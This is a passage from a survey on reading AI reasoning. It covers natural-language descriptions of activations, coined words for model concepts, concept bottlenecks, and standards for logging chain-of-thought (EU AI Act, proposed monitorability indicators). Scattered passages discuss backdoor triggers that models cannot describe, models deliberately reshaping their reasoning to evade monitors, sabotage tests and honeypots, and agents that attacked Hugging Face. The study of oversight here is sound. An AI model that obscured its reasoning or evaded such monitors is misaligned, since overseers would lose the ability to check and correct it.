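A language model that read only the descriptions answered questions about the original text as well as before, to within about one percentage point. But between 61% and 73% of the claims still had no support in the text. The new reward doesn't compare claims with the text either, so a false statement that helps the reconstructor can still raise it. A language model made these judgements, and Lek and colleagues warn that other differences between the experiments may explain part of the improvement.

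Denamganaï suggests training NLAs directly to prefer true descriptions over false alternatives. Nobody has tested this yet, and it would require people to know which descriptions are true.

### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto changes the model under study and leaves the NLA as it is. His method is a form of decodability supervision, which means training a model so that a simple program can read chosen information from its activations. He adds small linear readers to the model during training. One might predict from an activation whether the word "trademark" has just occurred. The model then has to reduce two losses at once:

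```
total loss = loss for predicting the next token + w × loss of the readers
```

The weight w sets how much the readers count. For the final tests, Dingeto trains new readers, called probes, because the model might have adapted to the old ones.

In the artificial stories and market scenes, the method worked almost perfectly. New verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly, and the private codes disappeared. Dingeto then applied the method to Pythia-160M, a very small language model, with 64 chosen words. The model gave the correct next token a probability about 1% lower on average (an increase in loss of about 0.01 nats), a difference that could be due to chance.

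Of the words a new verbalizer named, 44% were correct, compared with 6% for a model without the extra training. The probes were much more reliable. Given a true and a false claim about which words had occurred, a probe ranked the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the training. Dingeto also simulated an attacker who inserts the false word that lowers the reconstruction score least. The probe still ranked the true claim higher 95% of the time on the model with the extra training, but did no better than guessing on the model without it.

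An auditor would therefore do best to treat the English text as a list of claims and use the probe to check them. But the probe had no advantage on words that Dingeto hadn't chosen, so somebody has to decide during training what auditors will later want to know. Labelling whether a word has occurred is easy, but nobody has reliable labels for "the model intends to deceive the user". The information also faded within a few hundred steps of further training unless the readers stayed in place. And a model can store a fact without using it. When Dingeto changed the stored information, the model's behaviour hardly changed, so a correct reading of an activation may not explain the model's answer.

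### What a model can put into words

A verbalizer may be unable to express some of the information in an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it, and the researchers aren't sure that an NLA would find it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) claims that the states a language model can put into words form a global workspace. In cognitive science, a global workspace is a limited store of information that many specialised processes can use at once. If so, a verbalizer could reach much of the information that the model uses widely, but it could miss information that serves only one narrow process, as a backdoor trigger might.

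A fact can also influence the answer without passing through the activation that the NLA reads. That activation comes from one chosen position and layer, but the model can use any earlier token when it generates the next one. Denamganaï proposes a reader that takes in many activations together with the text, but hasn't built one.

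## New words for concepts that human languages lack

A verbalizer has to describe activations in English, even if English has no word for what the model has learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should therefore coin new words, or neologisms. Some would teach machines precise human concepts, and others would name concepts that only machines have.

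### The argument for new words

The argument for new words starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. For example, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised human experts, and nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it. Familiar labels can also mislead. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network, which tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give its concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways that researchers haven't found.

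The premise is only partly right. The chess program AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) shows that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its activations. Language models learn from human text, so they probably share even more of our concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that the gap between human and machine concepts will grow as machines surpass people. That seems plausible for systems that make discoveries, but existing words can already describe much of what an auditor wants to know, such as whether a model counted Ana's late return against her.

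Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that if people and models have different concepts, understanding a model is a problem of communication. Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they have developed words such as "fork" and "pin". On this view, a new word succeeds if people can use it to communicate something useful to the machine. This doesn't solve the problem of faithfulness, as they acknowledge, because people can use a word to control a model's answers without learning how the model produces them.

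A useful word also needs the right level of abstraction. We would hardly ever need a word for the exact position of the chairs around a table, while "thing" applies to almost everything. "Doomscroll" is in between. People stop using words that turn out to be too narrow or too vague, but a word that researchers train into a model doesn't go through this selection. Its breadth depends on the training examples the researchers choose.

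Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that a long enough English description might do in place of a new word, but they point out that it would be cumbersome to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. Without the word "house", we also couldn't form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse". This shows that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that we need them to understand AI.

### How to teach a model a word

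Before a language model does anything else with a token, it looks up a list of numbers for it, called the token's embedding. Neologism learning adds one new embedding and leaves everything else alone:

1. Freeze the model, so that none of its existing numbers can change.
2. Add a new word to its vocabulary, such as "~short", and give it the embedding of an ordinary word to start with.
3. Use the word in prompts, for example "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer." Pair each prompt with a good response that shows the concept and a bad one that doesn't.
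4. Adjust only the new embedding, so that the good responses become more likely.
5. Use the word in new prompts.

In slightly simplified form, the training reduces this loss:

```
gain(y) = log p_new(y | prompt) − log p_old(y | prompt)

loss = − log σ( β × (gain(good) − gain(bad)) )
       − log σ( β × gain(good) )
```

Here gain(y) measures how much more likely training has made the response y, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first part of the loss falls when the word makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one. In early experiments with this part alone, both responses became less likely and the model's text degenerated. The second part counteracts this by rewarding increases in the good response's probability.

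The method changes only 4,096 numbers in a model with about seven billion. If a prompt doesn't include the new word, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

### Length, variety and quality

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried the method on Gemma, a small Google model with two billion parameters. For the length experiment, they used 700 instructions and two target ranges, 400–600 and 600–1,000 words. Gemini, a stronger model, revised its answers until they were the right length. The researchers then replaced "Ensure" with the new word in the prompt "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". On new instructions, ordinary Gemma never met either target. With the new word, it met them much more often, though in one published example, a tiramisu recipe, it reached the target length partly by adding a troubleshooting section and a conclusion.

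The second word was for variety. Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, and the researchers calculated how likely it was to find the right one after repeated guesses. Random guessing succeeds 69% of the time after ten guesses and over 99% after 40. Gemma nearly always guesses 5 or 7, so it would succeed only about 20% of the time even after 100 guesses. The new word increased its chances substantially. This is a toy problem, but repetition is also unhelpful when people want a model to make several attempts at a hard question.

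In the third experiment, the new word stood for Gemma's own concept of a good response. Gemma wrote seven responses to each of 50 instructions and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained the word on the contrast between its highest-rated and lowest-rated responses. Gemma rated its responses 3.8 on average when asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. When asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often among its lowest-rated responses, so the researchers could learn something about Gemma's standards from the word, but they could also have learned this from the ratings.

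### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts on a newer, four-billion-parameter Gemma model. They then asked the model what each word meant, which they call self-verbalization. The model could often give a definition, even though the training examples contained none. For example, it described the word for wrong answers as "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

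The model could have made up such an answer, so they tested it with plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's own synonym or description, then measured whether the responses changed in the same way. To get fuller descriptions, they asked the model twelve questions about each word and had Gemini condense the answers into one instruction.

In the table, 0% means the model behaved as usual and 100% means it matched the training examples. For example, Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so a score of 98% corresponds to about two sentences.

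| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, but each score measures only one property of the responses. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Such a reply is certainly wrong, which explains the 127%. But the researchers had produced the training examples by asking for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. Someone who relied on the description would expect gibberish and might not be prepared for a plausible falsehood.

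In two cases, the model's synonyms for a new word seem to describe the word the researchers started from more than the concept they trained. The new word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The new word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

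### "Give me a lack answer"

In an early experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers. Gemma answered that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and included "lack" in its list. Hewitt writes in his blog post about the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, that they first took this for a failure. Then they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu became "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median length fell from 37 sentences to four.

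Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the same effect on a model as another word, though people would think the two unrelated. People may see more of a connection than that suggests, because a person asked for "a lack answer" might also leave things out. Other odd requests shortened the responses too. Asking for "a text answer" produced 17.7 sentences on average, though "a record answer" produced 42.8. The researchers don't compare "lack" with randomly chosen words, so we can't tell how unusual it is. It also works on Gemini, but this is weak evidence about models in general, because Google developed Gemma from the same research and technology.

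Even so, the example shows why auditors shouldn't judge a model's explanation by how sensible it sounds. Gemma's etymology was false, but one of the synonyms it produced, "lack", had a real effect. "Detailed" sounds like a good synonym for the word trained on long answers, but asking for "a detailed answer" reduced the average length from 778 words to 733. An auditor who judged by how sensible the synonyms sound would have kept "detailed" and rejected "lack". She should instead test each synonym by substituting it for the new word in a prompt. This shows only how the synonym affects the model's answers when it is used in a prompt, not whether the model relied on the same concept in an earlier answer.

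### Would plain English do?

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with ordinary instructions on Mistral 7B, an open model:

| Prompt | Average length, when asked for short answers | Suitability for children, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 303 words | 3.0 |
| New word | 53 words | 6.1 |
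| English instruction | 55 words | 6.9 |

The English instruction was about as good for length and better for children's answers. This is unsurprising because the researchers had used the same instructions to generate the training examples, so both concepts already had an English description. The seven concepts in the Gemma study also had English descriptions already. Such experiments can't show that English is inadequate for some useful concepts.

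The best candidate for such a word is one that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained to describe responses that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference response. People can't easily see this property in a text. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word, but only 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples instead. The researchers did not compare the word with the best description that someone could write.

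Stronger models also need less training to learn a word. Given ten examples in the prompt, Gemma got 46% of the way to the target behaviour on average across five concepts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 86% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 96%. For capable models, defining a new word in the prompt may be better than training an embedding, because an auditor can read ten examples but not a long list of numbers.

The argument about houseboats has mixed support, because the new words can be combined, but less reliably than ordinary ones. When Park and colleagues asked for an answer that was both short and suitable for children, the length was still only 82 words, but the suitability score fell to 4.1. In the Gemma study, pairs of words scored 52% when the researchers had trained each word with a single prompt wording, and 76% when they had used several.

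People can also use these new words with models, but models don't yet use them with people. Hewitt and his colleagues prevented Gemma from writing the new words. Park and colleagues didn't, and when they asked Mistral about the word for children's answers, it occasionally produced "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". They suspect these were failed attempts to write the new word. These inventions have no known use, unlike "clean null" and other expressions that AI agents have coined for each other. And because an embedding fits only the model that learned it, the new words wouldn't carry over to another company's system.

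### Teaching grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went in the opposite direction and tried to teach people concepts that a machine had developed. AlphaZero examines many possible continuations before it chooses a move. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and several weaker ones it rejected. They then looked for a list of numbers v, of the same length as an activation, that satisfies this condition at every step:

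```
v · (activation in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activation in a rejected line)
```

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something bad. A program picks a solution in which most of the numbers are zero. This solution, v, is meant to represent the idea behind AlphaZero's preference.

The researchers filtered the resulting vectors twice. First, they tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. This student had to agree with the final version's moves less than 20% of the time before training on examples of the concept, and then improve on new examples. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter removed 27.1% of the rest because their vectors weren't closer to the activations from AlphaZero's games than to those from human games. This filter finds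 ideas that are rare in human play, but people may still know some of them.

The students in the final test were four of the world's best players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them in its acknowledgements as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. The players first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

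| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, since the counts of gains and losses imply at least 0.3. The improvement is still probably more than chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

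It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have started looking for stranger moves, though they consider this less likely for such experienced players. When the student was a network, the researchers compared concept examples with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the human study had no such comparison.

One of the puzzles suggests what a concept might be. The grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour matters because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so White can later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. On new puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero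 out of four to two out of four.

Nobody gave the grandmasters a name or description for any concept. The researchers describe this one as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but warn that their words may not capture it fully. The study suggests that people can learn a machine's concept from examples before anyone can put it into words. Examples may be enough for a chess player, but an auditor has to tell others what she found, and they would find it hard to check a description like "it resembles these four positions".

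### Models that must use our words

Concept bottleneck models take the opposite approach and make the machine reason through concepts that people have already named. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the term in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). In a model for knee X-rays, for example, one part estimates features that doctors recognise, such as bone spurs. A second part uses only these estimates to predict how severe the arthritis is. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct the estimate and see how the prediction changes.

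However, the concept values can carry hidden information. Suppose the library's model gives each member a value between 0 and 1 for "has an overdue book now". It could learn to give 0.02 to members who have always returned books on time and 0.04 to those who, like Ana, were once late. An auditor would read both values as "no", but the second part of the model could use the difference to turn Ana away. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem, known as leakage. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would prevent this form of leakage, but it can reduce accuracy if the list of concepts leaves out something the task requires.

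For language models, a list of named concepts is almost certain to leave something out. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that uses only named concepts. Generating text requires far more information than a short list can hold, so the paper's text generator has a second channel whose contents have no names, trained not to carry the named concepts. People can steer the text by changing a named concept, but an auditor can no longer assume that everything important passes through the named concepts, and has to test whether the training kept the two channels separate.

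### Vectors in place of words

Eric Drexler's *QNRs* (2021) proposes using vectors, which are lists of numbers like embeddings, in place of words. This is a much bigger change than adding a few words to English. The resulting expressions, called quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs), are still structured like sentences, with parts that modify or refer to each other. "Carla has an overdue book" might become three linked vectors for the member, the state of the loan and the book. The loan vector could also express how late the book is and how reliable the record is, without a separate word for each shade of meaning. Machines could store, search and combine such expressions in very large collections.

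Drexler presented this as a research direction, not a working system. The visible structure would help an auditor see which expressions a conclusion draws on and which parts refer to Carla, but she would need a translation of every vector. When a prompt contains one neologism, the ordinary English around it limits what it can plausibly mean. A QNR has no surrounding human language, so its readers would depend on translations like those of an NLA, which tend to convey the topic correctly but get the details wrong.

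## Standards for recording and disclosing how AI systems reason

An auditor can inspect an AI system's reasoning, whatever language it is in, only if someone keeps a record of it and lets the auditor see it. A standard can help by specifying the record's notation, its vocabulary, what a log must contain, or what a developer must disclose.

If a library keeps its loan decisions in a notation such as RDF, an auditor can open them with any software that supports it. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025) lists and defines kinds of information that people may need about an AI system, so an auditor can tell whether two vendors' documents describe the same thing. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act covers the contents of logs, which gives an auditor evidence that a company might not otherwise have kept. In *Transparency Disclosures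 for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose figures that developers should publish about their models' chains of thought. These would help even an auditor who has no access to the system.

A record can meet one kind of standard and still be useless for an audit. For example, the library could publish valid RDF that leaves out the decision Ana complained about.

### What Article 12 requires

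The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its release, and supervise its daily operation. High-risk systems include those with certain uses in employment, education and law enforcement, and AI inside some regulated products such as medical devices. An AI system at a library's lending desk probably isn't high-risk.

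*Record keeping*, aai-institute's guide for developers, points out that the law mostly leaves open which data this means. The law is specific only about remote biometric identification, for example when cameras search a crowd for wanted people. In that case, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

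Suppose a company uses a language model to score job applicants. A log of events, inputs and outputs could look like this:

```
09:14:05  model version 3.2 receives application 5512 (copy stored)
09:14:21  model returns score 41 out of 100
09:20:40  recruiter opens the result
09:20:47  recruiter rejects the applicant
```

The log shows an auditor that the recruiter spent seven seconds on the decision, which is probably more informative than anything the model could have written. It doesn't show why the model gave a score of 41, but it does identify the model version and the application. If the company lets the auditor run that version, she can remove a gap in the applicant's employment history and see whether the score changes. A log without any reasoning can therefore support an audit of faithfulness if it preserves the exact inputs.

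Article 12 doesn't mention reasoning. A company could argue that a chain of thought is an event relevant to identifying risks and log it, but the article doesn't require this.

### Late standards and new dates

The EU has postponed these duties. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) gives the old and new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems for the uses listed in the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
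| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. These standards matter because the law presumes that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal.

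The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes delays in developing European AI standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how companies should manage quality, and were still developing the rest.

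Two draft standards cover logging. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are preparing ISO/IEC 24970. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, describes it as requirements for "logging of events in AI systems". National bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final draft stage. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), builds on ISO/IEC 24970 and went out for comment in May.

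The European draft is also organised around events. Its headings cover how to choose which events to log, how to store and protect the logs, and which events indicate a hazard or a substantial modification. None mentions reasoning. ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of terms for disclosure, and it doesn't require anyone to log a model's reasoning either.

The gap is wider for general-purpose models, the kind that write chains of thought. The Commission hadn't requested any standards for them by October 2026. It refers developers to a code of practice, which doesn't carry the same legal presumption.

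This work is also harder for outsiders to follow than W3C's. ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 12792, while anyone can read W3C's drafts online. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how Europe develops its AI standards.

### Five indicators for chains of thought

Davies and Bearman's report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy does address reasoning. It treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, where the later ones hardly matter if an early one fails, and proposes an indicator for each condition.

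| Condition | Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs a chain of thought for complex reasoning | Access and architecture | Raw chains and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | Naturalness | Average legibility from 0 to 4, by type of task |
| It reflects the computation | Faithfulness | Results of several tests, before and after the later stages of training |
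| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| Reading it adds something | Uplift | Monitor's performance with actions only, the chain only, and both |

The legibility scale runs from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model assigns the scores after its developers have calibrated it against human ratings. The scores measure whether a person who speaks the user's language could follow the reasoning without help, not whether the reasoning is correct or faithful.

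An average can also hide the chains an auditor most needs to know about. Suppose two developers each rate 100 chains:

| Developer | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 chains score 4, 20 score 3 | 3.8 |
| B | 95 chains score 4, 5 score 0 | 3.8 |

People can follow all of A's chains, but five of B's are unintelligible, and the model might be planning something harmful in those five. Developers should therefore publish the whole distribution. The proposal also counts only chains from tasks the model solved, so gibberish from failed attempts wouldn't lower the score.

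The faithfulness indicator combines planted hints, edits to the chain and paraphrases, because no single test detects every kind of unfaithfulness. Paraphrases, for example, can reveal information hidden in the exact wording.

Uplift, the improvement in detection from reading the chain of thought, needs three measurements because a small uplift can be a good or bad sign. Suppose a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful runs from the actions alone and 85 when it also reads the chain, an uplift of 25. For the next model, the uplift could fall to five because monitoring of actions has improved (80 and 85) or because the chain has become less useful (60 and 65).

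Davies and Bearman chose these five indicators from 21 candidates. They scored each candidate on how informative it is, how well people can already measure it, whether outsiders can verify it, and how easily and willingly developers would report it. About ten researchers reviewed the scores, but Davies and Bearman acknowledge that the middle of the scale depends on their own judgement. One rejected candidate was how strongly training puts pressure on the chain of thought. They call this the best-documented cause of obfuscation, but outsiders can't verify it and companies consider it highly sensitive. An auditor with all five indicators could therefore learn that a model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but not why.

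### What three developers report

Davies and Bearman compared the latest public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, up to mid-October 2026. All three companies publish something on legibility, and Google DeepMind's measure matches the proposed scale. The other measures differ more:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Scores for "unfaithful thinking" in an automated audit of behaviour | Its own faithfulness evaluations | No regular reports, but separate research papers |
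| Detection | Several adversarial datasets and tests of stealthy sabotage | Overall rates in ordinary conditions, separate scores in adversarial ones | Simulated sabotage, an internal codebase and honeypots (planted opportunities to misbehave) |
| Uplift | One sabotage test, with and without the reasoning | Monitors with different levels of access | Actions only, chain only, and both |

The companies also define legibility and faithfulness differently, so a better score from one company doesn't show that its model is easier to monitor. Young found that the choice of definition alone can change a faithfulness rate considerably.

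Davies and Bearman rate all three companies' reporting as full on uplift and partial on the other four indicators. They conclude that all five are feasible because at least one company has reported each. This is convincing for uplift, but for the others it shows only that companies can report part of what the proposal asks for.

The companies have nevertheless published unfavourable results. Besides OpenAI's admission about GPT-6 Astra, Google DeepMind described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones, though still legible. All three companies also report how well a model can deliberately reshape its chain of thought. OpenAI found this ability substantially higher in Astra than in its predecessor, and Anthropic found it slightly higher in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind found no increase in Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro after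 adjusting for length. Each company compared its model only with its own earlier ones, so these results don't show how the three companies' models compare with one another.

### Who can read the raw reasoning

Anyone who runs an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read everything it writes. The largest American developers are more restrictive. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it withheld the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary. In 2025 Google and Anthropic also began to show summaries of their main models' reasoning.

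Davies and Bearman, citing Anthropic and OpenAI, give two reasons for withholding the raw text. Other developers could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

In a pilot assessment in early 2026, participating developers shared internal models and their raw chains of thought with METR, an outside evaluator, under agreed terms. Google DeepMind says it may give evaluators access to raw chains if this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share information about a model's architecture with evaluators when that information is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that it could easily leak.

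Companies have a strong commercial reason to keep chains of thought secret, because others can train on them as worked solutions. Leng and colleagues, for example, used traces written by Claude to teach a small model their structured format. A competitor that collected millions of chains could copy abilities that were expensive to develop, and wouldn't have to copy the safeguards.

Recording a model's reasoning also raises a privacy problem. Suppose Ana returned a library book late and had also borrowed two books on depression, and the library's model writes in its reasoning that she may have been ill. The guess doesn't affect the decision, but it stays in a log that auditors may read years later. Standards that required companies to keep all reasoning would create many such records about people who never complained.

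But nobody outside the company can verify a legibility or faithfulness score without the text it came from. OpenAI says its monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders can't test that claim without the agents' reasoning. A summary is a poor substitute because it may omit what the auditor is looking for. In Young's study, mentions of planted hints similarly appeared far more often in the models' chains of thought than in their answers.

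Davies and Bearman would give access only to qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the company. This seems right for raw chains, since a confidentiality agreement and a secure room make it hard to copy millions of them. It works less well for architecture, because an evaluator could reveal an important design choice in one sentence. Someone independent would also have to decide who qualifies, because developers could otherwise choose lenient auditors. Ana would still see only what the library shows her. For disputes like hers, the library could keep the reasoning for a limited time and let an independent reviewer open only the record of the contested decision.

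### Is it too early to standardise?

A fixed format is easiest to enforce when a program can check it, but the program checks only the form of a record. Suppose a standard required every loan decision to include a reason of at least one sentence. The library's model would write one each time, and the library would pass inspection because every field was complete, even if the reasons had no effect on the model's decisions. A required legibility score would have the same weakness as a training reward for readable text.

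The measures are also still changing. In July 2026, Davies and Bearman measured legibility as the share of reasoning tokens that counted as human language. By November they had replaced that measure, so a law that had adopted it would already be out of date.

In Europe, the legal deadline for logging standards came before technical agreement on them. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. According to the law firm CMS, these included fewer stages before publication and a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. Several members of the technical committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

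But waiting has risks too. If developers publish nothing, monitorability can decline for years before a failure reveals it. Companies may also hesitate to give up performance for readable reasoning unless they can see their competitors doing the same. Disclosure won't necessarily change what developers do. OpenAI reported Astra's decline, drew a lot of criticism and released the model anyway, but the disclosure gave critics something specific to respond to. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues have since proposed that developers report externally verified figures for opaque serial depth. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan want developers who move away from written reasoning to show that their models haven't become harder to monitor.

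Davies and Bearman try to avoid premature standards by specifying what developers should disclose but not which tests they should use. They hope this makes the figures harder to game, and that a company that games one indicator will look inconsistent on another. However, each company can choose the test that makes its model look best, and the results remain hard to compare, one of the problems the proposal is meant to solve.

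It would help to standardise how developers report a faithfulness test before standardising the test itself. Developers could use any test but would have to publish the prompts, the instructions to the judge and the number of cases, so that others could repeat it on models they can access. Rules for event logs can be firmer now, because an auditor can check a recorded time or input against other evidence. For chains of thought, an independent evaluator could add a few tests that are the same for every company but change with each round, so that developers can't train for them. The evaluator would need the raw chains of thought to run these tests.
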